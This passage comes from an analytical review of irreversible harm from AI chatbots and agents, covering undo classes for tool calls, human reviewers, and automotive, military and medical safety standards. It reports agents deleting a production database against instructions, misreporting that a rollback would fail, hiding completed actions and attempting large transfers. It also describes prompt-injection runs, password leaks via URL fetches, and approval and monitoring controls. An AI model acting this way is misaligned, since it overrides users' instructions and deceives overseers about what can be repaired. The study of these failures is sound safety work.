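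The ethical reply is more useful for a single conversation, because it explains why compensation can fail even when there is plenty of money. Bajcsy and Fisac's idea of critical needs also answers much of the objection, although they don't use it for this purpose. It lets us ask whether the person again has what she must not lose, rather than whether the world is exactly as it was. Jones doesn't get his afternoon back, but he hasn't gone without anything he needed.

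A more practical difficulty is that either choice may cause irreversible losses. Cutting the use of fossil fuels can increase reliance on nuclear power, which also has lasting risks. Courts have made an exception when an injunction would itself harm the environment, for example by closing a logging road that foresters needed to remove diseased trees before the infection spread. Lichtman, in *Irreparable Benefits*, criticises courts for weighing irreparable harms before trial while ignoring benefits that are just as impossible to recover. Similarly, refusing to answer a question doesn't always prevent irreparable harm. A chatbot that refuses every medical question avoids giving fatal advice, but it may also fail to tell someone without a doctor that his symptoms need an ambulance.

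Flexibility can also be worth less than it looks. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better by limiting their own choices, as Ulysses did when he had himself bound to the mast. A company that could withdraw a system but can't bring itself to has lost the 6 in the example. Given Breyer's observation about half-built projects, a company would be sensible to decide before launch what evidence will trigger withdrawal, and to give that decision to someone who didn't build the system.

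### Is irreparability already part of severity?

Many severity scales already include permanence. The US military scale distinguishes permanent disability from an injury that costs a few working days, and the Guiding Principles make remedy one of the components of severity. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) also take permanence into account in *HALF*, which tests language models for bias. They give a weight of 3 to uses in which bias can cause irreversible harm, such as medical decision support, legal judgment and recruitment. Education and translation, where they consider the consequences more reversible, get 2, and general-purpose chatbots and news summaries get 1. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that medical translation, for example, would belong in the top group. A general-purpose chatbot would also belong there when somebody asks it about chest pain.

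The paper reports that the weights substantially change how eight models rank. This looks doubtful, because its "unweighted" totals match each model's score on just one of the twelve datasets. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth both in a plain average of all twelve and with the weights applied, and no model moves by more than one place between those two rankings.

Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, treat reversibility and duration as attributes that make a harm more or less severe. They also describe how eleven ethical theories would regard reversibility. It matters a great deal to a utilitarian, because a lasting harm causes more suffering, but little to a rights theorist, because violating a right is wrong even if the violator later undoes the damage. Bajcsy and Fisac's demand that critical needs be met "at all times" is closer to the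 rights-based view.

Adding irreparability to a severity score can count the same thing twice. Suppose an assessor gives a week of blindness 2 points and permanent blindness 4 points because it lasts longer. If she then doubles the score of every irreversible harm, permanent blindness gets 8 points, four times the score of the temporary kind, and both increases are due to its permanence. Khan and Prithula's proposal has this problem, because they say the ethical score should rise sharply for harms that are both long-lasting and irreversible, and irreversible harms are usually long-lasting.

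But the severity of a harm doesn't determine whether it can be repaired. The man whose bank returned his savings would otherwise have suffered a grave loss. If an assistant deletes a woman's only photograph of a forgettable lunch, her loss is irreparable but hardly matters. A single score for both properties would not distinguish a small permanent loss from a large one that other people can repair.

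The cleanest solution is to grade a harm's severity as if nobody were going to help, and to assess separately whether it can be repaired. Natural healing, such as a bruise fading, then affects the severity grade because it happens without help, while refunds, treatment and public corrections count as repair. Severity determines how much the harm matters. A designer also needs to know whether it can be repaired afterwards, because prevention is the only protection against a grave loss that nobody can repair.

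This also suggests how to read "often irreparable" in Bajcsy and Fisac's account. A reasonable position, between requiring irreparability and ignoring it, is that a repair takes a harm out of the safety-critical class only if it arrives before the person has had to go without something she needs. Few grave harms can be repaired that soon. Requiring irreparability would let a company escape the label by promising compensation, and ignoring it would count a loss that the bank reversed in an hour the same as one that lasted for life.

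### Repair that is partial, late or out of reach

Many repairs are partial, so it makes sense to judge the loss that remains. Khan and Prithula note that trauma often persists despite treatment, and that stigma may remain even after someone has cleared their name. Suppose a screening tool confuses a job applicant with a convicted fraudster. The company corrects its records and apologises, but it has already hired someone else. The remaining harm is small if she finds a similar job within a fortnight, but if other employers have copied the false record, it may keep her out of her profession despite the company's correction and apology.

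This is why ranking whole categories of harm by reversibility doesn't work well. Khan and Prithula rank eleven categories by their own judgment. They rate environmental harm the most irreversible and financial or occupational harm the least, because restitution, insurance or a new job can usually repair financial or occupational harm. Physical and medical harm comes third, below damage to infrastructure, although it includes death. The financial ranking is fair on average, but it would mislead anyone assessing the harm to the care worker who lost nearly all her savings between jobs.

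Her case shows that a harm can be repairable for only a limited time. A payment of $2,700 this week would cover the gap and keep her in her home. If a court awards her the full $4,000 with interest two years later, she may already have lost the flat and the new job. Some medical harms are similar, because an antidote may work for only a few hours. So designers need to compare how long a harm stays repairable with how long it takes somebody to notice it. If a bank can recall a payment for only 24 hours, a customer who checks her account once a week will usually notice the problem too late.

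A harm can also be irreparable when a remedy exists but the victim cannot obtain it, for example when a court can calculate the damages but the company that owes them is insolvent. *Irreparable Harm from Patent Infringement* reports that the US appeals court for patent cases has found harm irreparable where the infringer could not pay damages.

The care worker has a legal remedy, but a more ordinary obstacle, the cost of suing, might keep her from using it. Suppose a lawyer would charge her $2,500 and she has an even chance of winning back her $4,000. On average she would recover $2,000, which is $500 less than the fee, so she would be sensible not to sue. She also has only $300 left to pay the lawyer, and she would have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the loss.

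Companies could make many ruinous financial losses reparable by arranging for an insurer or a compensation fund to pay within days, without requiring proof of fault, but no payment could repair a death. A company that relies on such payments should check how often they have reached people like the care worker before their rent was due.

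## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

An AI agent carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a payroll program, an email account or a database. A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent may act on the same mistake itself within seconds.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The payroll tool needs an employee, an amount and a reason, but the user has supplied only a first name. The language model inside the agent can request the missing details or guess them. If it guesses, it writes a tool call, a structured request with every field filled in, and ordinary software passes this to the payroll system. The payroll system can't detect that the details were guessed, so it makes the payment. The model then acts on the payment confirmation, perhaps by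 emailing the wrong Sarah and reducing the department's bonus budget. Someone then has to correct all three errors, and agents usually leave no record of the assumption that caused them.

### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes labelling each tool call by how far someone could recover from it. The label assumes that the tool does what the agent requested, so it covers mistaken requests but not broken tools. The examples below are the paper's draft labels for database tools and for Git, a program that keeps successive versions of files.

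| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act freely | Reading the changes that are waiting to go into the next saved version |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | Saving those changes as a new version |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again |
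| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Clearing the list of waiting changes, which can lose the version of a file that was on it |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | Running a command that overwrites database entries |

A call that isn't in the registry counts as R4. A call's details and the precautions around it can also change its class. For example, overwriting a private file can move to R1 if the system first confirms that it has saved a copy.

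An agent's action can be undone exactly only if three conditions hold: somebody recorded the earlier state in full, the agent already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

The third requirement explains why nobody can undo a disclosure. Suppose a clinic's agent emails one patient's test results to another patient. The clinic still has the results, so there is nothing to restore from a backup, and deleting the email doesn't change what the recipient knows once she has read it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put every intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message.

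This rule also puts an email announcing that the clinic is closed on Monday in the same class as the leaked test results. The classes therefore can't replace a severity grade, and Waghmare and Sufi don't present them as one.

### How reliable are the labels?

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It puts 333 tools in R0 and 115 in R4, with the rest in between. AI systems helped draft and audit these labels.

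Developers can already attach hints to a tool under this standard, for example that it only reads data or may destroy something. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes for the 481 tools they could compare. The converted hints differed from their own labels for 118 tools, giving a higher class for 85 and a lower one for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the hints can't mark an action as compensable. The comparison can't show which label is right when the two differ.

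The human check was weak. Sufi, one of the two authors, rated 148 of the 150 tools he reviewed, and 75 of his ratings matched the registry. He made 139 of the 148 ratings by approving, in batches, what an AI system had proposed. The mismatches are still informative, because 67 of his ratings were higher than the registry's and only six were lower. The registry had put 31 of the sampled tools in R1, where an agent may act first and notify someone afterwards. Sufi agreed about one of them and gave the other 30 a higher class, which would require approval. Disagreements this large about what counts as restorable would greatly change what an agent may do without approval.

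Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Some runs included an attack, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link the success to a particular action in 29 of them. Their rules would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simpler rule, requiring approval before any action that writes data, would have caught 18.

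All 11 extra cases depend on treating a page fetch as a possible disclosure once the agent has read data. The rules do this because an agent can leak a password by requesting a web address that contains it. If fetching a page counts as ordinary reading, the result falls back to 18 out of 29. The choice is defensible, but the 29 out of 29 depends on how web access is classified and comes from a small, selected group of runs, so it doesn't show that the classes catch attacks in general.

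The rules would also interrupt people often. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, they would have required approval 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. The agent had originally succeeded in 770 of those runs, but only 119 of these would have finished without an approval request. The replay can't show how people would have responded to the requests, or whether any harm would have been prevented.

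### Restoring a file can erase someone else's work

Suppose an agent enters the wrong price in a shared document at ten o'clock, and a colleague rewrites the delivery terms at eleven. At noon somebody notices the error and restores the copy saved before ten. This corrects the price but also erases the colleague's changes.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this sequence on four versions of a text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A more cautious procedure, which restores the file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did, left the agent's error in place and left the decision to a person. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both edits were on the same line, the merge also left the decision to a person.

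The same problem arose with databases. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. This returned the database to its original state, so a check against that state would have passed even though the new row was lost. In a Git example, a colleague saved a new version after the agent had saved one. Going back one version then removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. An evaluation of an undo procedure therefore has to check both whether it removes the mistake and whether it keeps what other people have done since.

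Whether an action is reversible can depend on the browser. When the researchers closed a tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, reopening the tab recovered the text in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a formatted editor was lost in all three. Labelling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would therefore be wrong for some users.

### A deleted production database

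In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his posts at the time, the agent deleted the live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

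The deletion could be undone because Lemkin had access to a saved copy. If he had believed the agent's statement and started again from scratch, the loss could have become permanent. The opposite error, in which an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists and then deletes something, would be more dangerous. Operators should therefore test a restore to find out what is recoverable, rather than ask the agent.

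### Do agents stop when they should?

An agent could avoid many of these problems by asking before it acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models do so, using 263 pairs of tasks built in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are nearly identical, but one contains a single flaw that should make the agent refuse or ask for clarification, such as a missing detail, two conflicting records or a broken tool. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the sound task and abstains from the flawed one.

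This design prevents an agent from scoring well by always acting or always refusing, since either policy fails every pair. An agent that abstains at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, and the lowest-scoring model passed 33.0%. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly but 59.1% of the flawed ones.

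The models were no more careful when a task would change something. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of flawed tasks that called for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that called only for a report. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models don't adjust their caution to irreversible side effects. Their data support a slightly narrower claim, because the benchmark separates tasks by whether they change something, and some changes are easy to reverse.

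Given contradictory instructions for rebooking a flight, seven models cancelled the existing reservation before pointing out the contradiction. In 2.6% of runs on flawed tasks, the agent carried out the action and then claimed it hadn't, so the user would not know there was anything to repair. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Where the flaw emerged during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the warning sign, so lack of information was often not the cause.

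Each model attempted each task once, another language model judged the replies, and AI systems generated all the simulated workplaces. Three human annotators rated 94% to 98% of 100 sampled pairs as well designed, so bad tasks probably don't explain the low scores. The models tested were available by May 2026, and later ones may do better.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this behaviour partly to how developers score agents. They cite earlier work in which graders for web agents gave zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. Under such scoring, guessing is a better strategy than stopping. They propose that software outside the model should check each call for missing information, unconfirmed facts and missing authority, and block any call with such a gap until someone resolves it. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios, these checks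 blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and allowed between 75% and 92% of authorised ones.

### Limits on irreversible steps

Researchers tried to build caution into the agent itself before language models could use tools. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed *relative reachability*, which penalizes an agent when its actions put situations out of reach that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room can no longer reach any situation with an intact vase, so it is penalized even if nobody mentioned the vase. Opening a door incurs little penalty, because the robot can close it again.

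Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues trained a second policy to return a robot to its starting point, and stopped the robot when this policy was unlikely to succeed. In 2021 Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a network to judge which of two observations came first. If the order is always obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change from one to the other probably can't be reversed.

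These methods worked mostly in small simulated worlds. Comparing every reachable situation isn't practical in an office, and no sensor can measure what the recipient of an email has learned. Alexander Turner and colleagues avoided listing situations by penalising changes in how well an agent could pursue a set of other goals, and later applied this to a larger game. Recent work on agents that call tools examines the calls. Waghmare and Sufi describe POLAR, a 2026 system, as close in motivation to their own. POLAR searches for a sequence of calls that would reverse a proposed call, and rejects the proposed call if its reversibility is too low.

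Another approach is to limit the total irreversibility of an agent's actions. In *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a framework for military agents, each tool call has an irreversibility score between 0 and 1. When the sum of the scores reaches a budget set by the commander, the agent must stop until a person authorises it to continue. This is meant to catch a series of minor steps that are each acceptable but together commit the operator to something irreversible.

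The budget is much less useful against a single grave action. In Sahoo's invented scenario, each surveillance drone has a budget of 5. No action can score more than 1, so a completely irreversible one uses only a fifth of the budget and doesn't trigger the stop. A further rule restricts drones to reversible actions once less than 60% of the budget remains, but it wouldn't prevent a first irreversible action either. Agents must submit their planned calls and how much of the budget they expect to use, which would help if somebody reads the plan. A budget therefore needs a separate rule for R4 actions, such as requiring authorisation for each one.

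### Can review and undo replace prevention?

Sriram Nagaraj of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) that an AI agent's actions can't be undone when the harm is irreversible. They use "prevention" to mean making the harmful action impossible, for example by taking away an agent's access to payments.

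The paper's main example, which uses illustrative figures, is a customer-service agent that can send money. In the worst case the paper considers, about 59 sessions in every 10,000 include an irreversible transfer of at least $50,000. The firm requires the average loss in its worst 1% of sessions to stay below $2,500. The worst 1% of 10,000 sessions is 100 sessions, and if 59 of them lose at least $50,000 each, the average is at least $29,500. Even if review and undo eliminated all the firm's other losses, the average would stay above the limit.

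The result assumes that review and undo have no effect on the irreversible transfers. This is true of undo by definition, but whether it is true of review depends on how the firm has arranged its controls. An employee who reads a log the next morning can't stop a transfer, but one who must approve each transfer before the money leaves can. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this, and say that the result weakens in proportion to the share of transfers that review can block.

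In their simulation, a reviewer who stops 90% of the harmful transfers still misses about six in every 10,000 sessions. Even if each of these were only $50,000, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions would be $2,950, which is over the limit. At 92% it would fall below the limit. But many of the simulated transfers are much larger, and without review the average loss in the worst 1% is about $148,000. To meet the limit, she would have to stop just over 98% of the harmful transfers, assuming her success doesn't depend on their size. Review before the action can therefore replace prevention in principle, but only if it is much more reliable than Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian's automated checks, which achieved 87.5% to 91% in their own scenarios. Whether people can do better depends on the conditions in which they approve actions.

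The requirement is stricter for firms that run more sessions. In another simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, reviewers can block transfers. More review brings the chance of a catastrophic transfer below the firm's limit of 1 in 1,000 sessions, while making more actions undoable has no effect on it. Even with maximum review, the chance is about 6.6 in 10,000, or about 660 irreversible transfers a year for a firm that runs a million sessions a year.

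Another version of the argument covers monitoring while an agent runs. It assumes that the irreversible event happens instantly, at a random moment and at a rate λ that no monitor can influence. The chance that the event happens within a period *T* is then 1 − e^(−λ*T*), however many monitors there are. This follows directly from the assumption. The simulation illustrates the result but doesn't test it, because it draws the time of the event independently of the monitoring.

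Real payments are different because an agent has to request a payment before the bank makes it, and a control can operate between those two steps. Nagaraj and Lee reply that a mandatory delay or confirmation step counts as prevention because it changes what the agent can do. By that definition, the employee who approves every transfer is part of prevention, and much of the apparent disagreement is about what "prevention" means.

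A system can ask a person for approval only when a monitor finds something suspicious, but then any error the monitor misses goes through without review. It can instead require approval for every irreversible action. The argument is persuasive against relying on the first kind of approval, but much less so against the second. A firm can also combine the second kind with a hard limit, as trading desks do when their order system rejects any order above a fixed size.

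Engineers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible for a while by delaying it. A clinic could hold its agent's outgoing emails for an hour, but this helps only if a member of staff checks the outbox in that time and deletes any email with the wrong patient's results.

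## What difference does a human in the loop make?

The staff member who checks the clinic's outbox is a *human in the loop*, a person who decides whether an AI output takes effect. Her value as a safeguard depends on how often she notices that an email contains the wrong patient's results. If she approves everything without reading it, the clinic is no safer than if the agent sent its emails directly, though its managers may believe it is.

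### Four human roles

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends 50 units of insulin for a patient who needs 5. The patient is the person at risk. The pharmacist is a supervisor who can veto the dose by refusing to release it, the nurse acts on the advice by injecting it, and the patient's brother, sitting by the bed, is a bystander. The pharmacist has the best chance of preventing the harm because she can compare the dose with the patient's record before releasing it. The nurse may think that 50 units is a lot but assume that the pharmacist has checked. The brother probably won't notice anything until after the injection, although he can still call for help.

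The person at risk from an AI's advice may never see it. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society gave an example in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the proceedings of a US workshop. New York City offered businesses a chatbot to help them understand the law, but its incorrect answers put the rights of employees and renters at risk. A landlord might have been pleased with a wrong answer, so feedback from users wouldn't have revealed the problem. His tenant would have had to find out which law he was breaking and file a complaint to protect herself.

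At home, one person may have three of the four roles. A woman with diabetes asks a chatbot for an insulin dose, decides whether to trust the answer and injects herself. She is the last safeguard, and she is also the person harmed if the dose is wrong. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which causes confusion, so she becomes less able to correct the mistake as the harm develops. The hospital pharmacist doesn't have this problem because an overdose affects the patient.

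### Controllability in cars

Car makers use ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, to decide how much safety work each hazard needs. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper about in-wheel electric motors, describes the method. Engineers assess the severity of the harm, the chance that the vehicle will be in a situation where the hazard matters (exposure), and controllability. These three factors determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards below A are rated QM, for "quality management", which means normal engineering practice is enough.

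The standard defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", who may include the driver, passengers and people near the vehicle (quoted in Van Eikema Hommes, 2016, *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, a report for the US road-safety regulator). It has four classes of controllability.

| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm |
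|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No figure |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

In Van Eikema Hommes's example, a driver leaves a highway on a tightly curved ramp with adaptive cruise control on. The system keeps a set distance from the car ahead, but its forward radar may not work well enough on the bend to slow the car safely, so the car could hit the one in front. The severity is in the highest class and the exposure is low. The standard's sample table puts the loss of a driver-assistance system in C0 or C1, presumably because the driver can brake. The hazard is therefore rated QM, which means it needs no special safety work in this scenario even though it is potentially fatal. If the engineers had chosen C3, the rating would have been ASIL B.

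The rating therefore depends on how quickly drivers realise they have to brake. Van Eikema Hommes found it unclear what evidence supported C0 or C1, given the many problems pilots have had sharing control with automated systems. The hazard's final rating could still be higher, because engineers have to use the worst result from the driving situations they consider.

Good evidence would be hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of drivers can avoid a harm, engineers would need to expose 29 randomly chosen drivers to the hazard in a test, and all 29 would have to avoid the harm. To show the same for 99%, they would need 299 drivers. Reactions also depend on the driver's age and health, the design of the warning and the level of automation. As Van Eikema Hommes points out, many of these design details don't exist yet when engineers assign the ASIL.

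The classes would be hard to apply to a chatbot. The lowest class treats a hazard that 89% of people could avoid the same as one that nobody could. An average would also combine the pharmacist, who would immediately question a dose of 50 units, with a newly diagnosed patient who doesn't know what a normal dose is. The standard also covers only hazards from "malfunctioning behavior", according to the definition in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). A chatbot may give a dangerous answer without malfunctioning, as in the metal bowl example. It is doubtful that even the cruise-control example involves a malfunction, since the designers expected the radar's limits.

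### Who controls the hazard?

For software, the US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* has engineers combine severity with a *software control category*, which describes how much control the software has over the hazard. They should not rely on severity and probability alone, because past data can't show how likely a particular software function is to fail. Severity and control category together give a criticality index from 1 to 5, and a lower number requires more thorough analysis and testing.

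| Control category | What the software does | Index if the harm is catastrophic | Index if the harm is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls the hazard, and nobody can safely detect a problem and intervene | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the hazard but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 |
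| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no action is needed to avoid an accident | 3 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over the hazard and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 |

A monitor might sound an alarm when a patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, so that a nurse can give him glucose. The nurse carries out the treatment, but the monitor belongs in category 2 because she has to act at once and has no reason to act if the alarm fails. The patient could die, so the index is 1, the same as for a machine that controls the hazard alone. When the harm would be catastrophic, leaving time to intervene does not change a system's index.

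The third category is the most relevant to AI advice. It requires redundant sources of safety information, so the insulin recommendation belongs there only if the pharmacist who has to approve it can check the dose against something other than the AI's output, such as the laboratory results and a separate calculation. If all she has is a summary that the same AI wrote, her approval is not an independent check.

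Tran, Tran and Tran (2022), in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the principle behind the scheme: software with more autonomy over a hazard needs more work to show that it is reliable. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that less autonomy always means less risk. Pilots using partly automated controls have sometimes misunderstood which mode the aircraft was in, with dangerous results. Engineers may also be unable to verify early in a project that safeguards are independent. DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, avoids both problems by basing its requirements on severity alone. This is the most cautious approach, but it doesn't reduce the requirements for a developer whose software has an excellent human supervisor.

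*MIL-STD-882E* also ranks ways of reducing risk. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then change the design, then add protective devices. Warning devices come fourth, and signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last. Engineers should avoid relying only on this last group when the harm could be catastrophic or critical. A line under a chatbot's reply telling the user to consult a doctor belongs in this group, as does a policy telling staff to check what the AI writes.

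### Medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum is a voluntary group of national regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sorts medical software that runs independently of a hardware device into four categories, based on the patient's situation and how the software's output is used. Category IV has the greatest potential impact on the patient or public health, and category I has the least.

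| What the output is for | Patient in a critical situation | Patient in a serious situation | Patient in a non-serious situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating or diagnosing | IV | III | II |
| Driving the patient's management | III | II | I |
| Informing the patient's management | II | I | I |

Output that treats or diagnoses leads to action immediately or soon. Output that "drives" management helps a clinician choose the next test or treatment, and output that "informs" it supplies options or background that won't lead to prompt action. A situation is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid harms such as death or long-term disability.

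Two of the regulators' examples concern skin lesions. Software that analyses the shape of a lesion and diagnoses it as malignant or benign is in category IV. Software that photographs a lesion and tracks its growth, to add to the other information a clinician uses, is in category III. The cancer is equally dangerous in both cases, but the categories differ because the clinician in the second case has other evidence and makes the diagnosis.

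The definitions also partly reflect the user's ability to catch an error. In a critical situation, time pressure may leave her unable to reflect on the output. In a serious situation, the disease usually progresses more slowly, so she has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. However, if she is a lay user without specialist support, the regulators treat a serious situation as critical. This moves the software up one category, which partly accounts for cases where the patient herself is the last person able to catch an error.

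The category of their own insulin example depends on what "support" means. They put software that calculates mealtime insulin doses for people with diabetes in category II, because it helps with treatment in a serious situation. But a patient usually calculates a mealtime dose alone. Category II is correct if a clinic appointment three months ago counts as professional support, but the software belongs in category III if support means somebody who can check tonight's dose. The second reading makes more sense for safety, since a doctor can't correct a dose they never see.

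The categories depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose and don't measure how often a clinician would catch a wrong output. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the earlier scheme with more detail about the human's role. It distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

- *Autonomous* software affects care without any user intervention.
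- *Conditionally autonomous* software does so only for some results.
- *Supervised* software needs no approval, but a user watches it and can stop it.
- *Non-autonomous* software gives a user information to consider before deciding.

The regulators' example of conditional autonomy is software that filters out normal findings and sends abnormal ones to a clinician. This may save a radiologist hours a day, but if the software files a scan with a tumour as normal, no clinician looks at it. A hospital therefore has to check the scans that the software clears as well as the ones it flags.

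### Does a good reviewer make the interaction less critical?

The three schemes differ in how much a human safeguard reduces the safety requirements. Under ISO 26262, confidence that the driver can avoid harm can help place a potentially fatal hazard in the class that needs no special safety work. The military standard still requires some safety work on software that only informs decisions about a potentially fatal hazard. IMDRF's matrix lowers the category by at most two steps as the software's role shrinks, and software that gives advice in a critical situation never falls to category I, the lowest.

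The military standard's approach is better for AI systems. A reviewer makes harm less likely, but an overdose she misses is just as deadly. Her ability to catch errors is also easier to assume than to prove. A developer could first ask whether the exchange could cause a grave, irreparable loss if nobody intervened, then decide how much they can reasonably rely on a person to prevent it. The insulin recommendation remains safety-critical when a pharmacist reviews it, but the AI needs fewer safeguards of its own if she has been shown to catch nearly every dangerous dose.

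### What a reviewer needs

To be a real barrier, a person needs enough time, the right information, competence, authority and a judgement that doesn't simply follow the AI's. If one of these is missing, the others can be useless. An expert pharmacist with 20 seconds per prescription may not have time to open the patient's record. If she has plenty of time but no access to the record, she can't know that this patient needs 5 units. A new assistant may have both the time and the record and still not recognise the danger. A nurse may recognise it but have no authority to overrule the prescription.

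Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, gave the workshop an example in which people watching self-driving cars were formally "in the loop" but could not intervene in time to prevent a crash.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, whose members study how people use technology, turned these requirements into a policy statement. *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* calls for live information about how reliable an AI system is in the current situation, prominent alerts when a person must step in, and new training whenever the software changes. It also calls on developers to test whether typical users can detect a failure and take over before an accident. The test should account for distraction and inattention, which long periods of reliable automation make more likely.

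The society's recommendations would create work for its members, but the last one is hard to dispute. A developer who tests only alert volunteers who expect a failure will overestimate how well people perform in ordinary use.

Independence is harder to arrange than the other requirements, because seeing a recommendation changes how people think about the problem. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice with too little checking. According to HFES, people tend to start from the AI's recommendation and then look for information that supports or contradicts it, which encourages them to confirm it. A hospital could reduce this bias by having the pharmacist write down a dose before she sees the AI's. That takes longer, and she may resent doing it repeatedly for routine prescriptions.

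### How much the catch rate matters

Suppose an AI makes a million recommendations a year in a hospital, and 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones would let 100 reach patients. If the AI sways her so that she catches only half, 500 would reach patients, even though the AI and the written procedure are the same.

David Bates, a physician at Harvard, told the workshop he was concerned that people would oversee AI less closely as it became more accurate. If they do, more harmful recommendations can get past review even though the AI makes fewer of them. Suppose an update reduces harmful recommendations to 1 in 4,000, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees an error, starts catching half of them instead of 90%. The reviewer would then miss a harmful recommendation in 1 of every 8,000 cases, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the update.

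False alarms also discourage reviewers from objecting. If the reviewer in the original example wrongly rejects 2% of the good recommendations, she makes 19,980 mistaken rejections a year and 900 correct ones, so about 96% of her rejections are wrong. Her colleagues may start complaining about delays, and she may reasonably conclude that she should object less often, which would unintentionally lower her catch rate.

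Adding a second reviewer helps much less than it seems if the two don't judge independently. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a hospital AI's outputs contains an error, and each reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the outputs they check. Two independent reviewers would leave errors in 1 in 100,000 outputs. But if the second automatically accepts half of what the first has approved and checks the rest properly, she misses 55% of the errors that reach her, which leaves errors in about 1 in 18,000 outputs. Doubling the reviewing staff then cuts the errors that get through by less than half.

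### When the clinician misleads the AI

A doctor who has already made a diagnosis may ask an AI for a second opinion. This protects the patient only if the AI can disagree. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning changes the AI's answer.

The researchers tested eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran several of the models at different reasoning settings, which made 21 versions in all. Each version first suggested possible diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. In the expert condition, the clinician's list of diagnoses included the correct one. In the misleading condition, the researchers left out the correct diagnosis and replaced the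 recommended steps with mistakes that an inexperienced clinician might make.

After the models saw the expert's reasoning, the share of runs in which they repeated at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The correct diagnosis also appeared in their lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain may reflect better reasoning, but a model could also improve its score by repeating the expert's list, which contained the answer.

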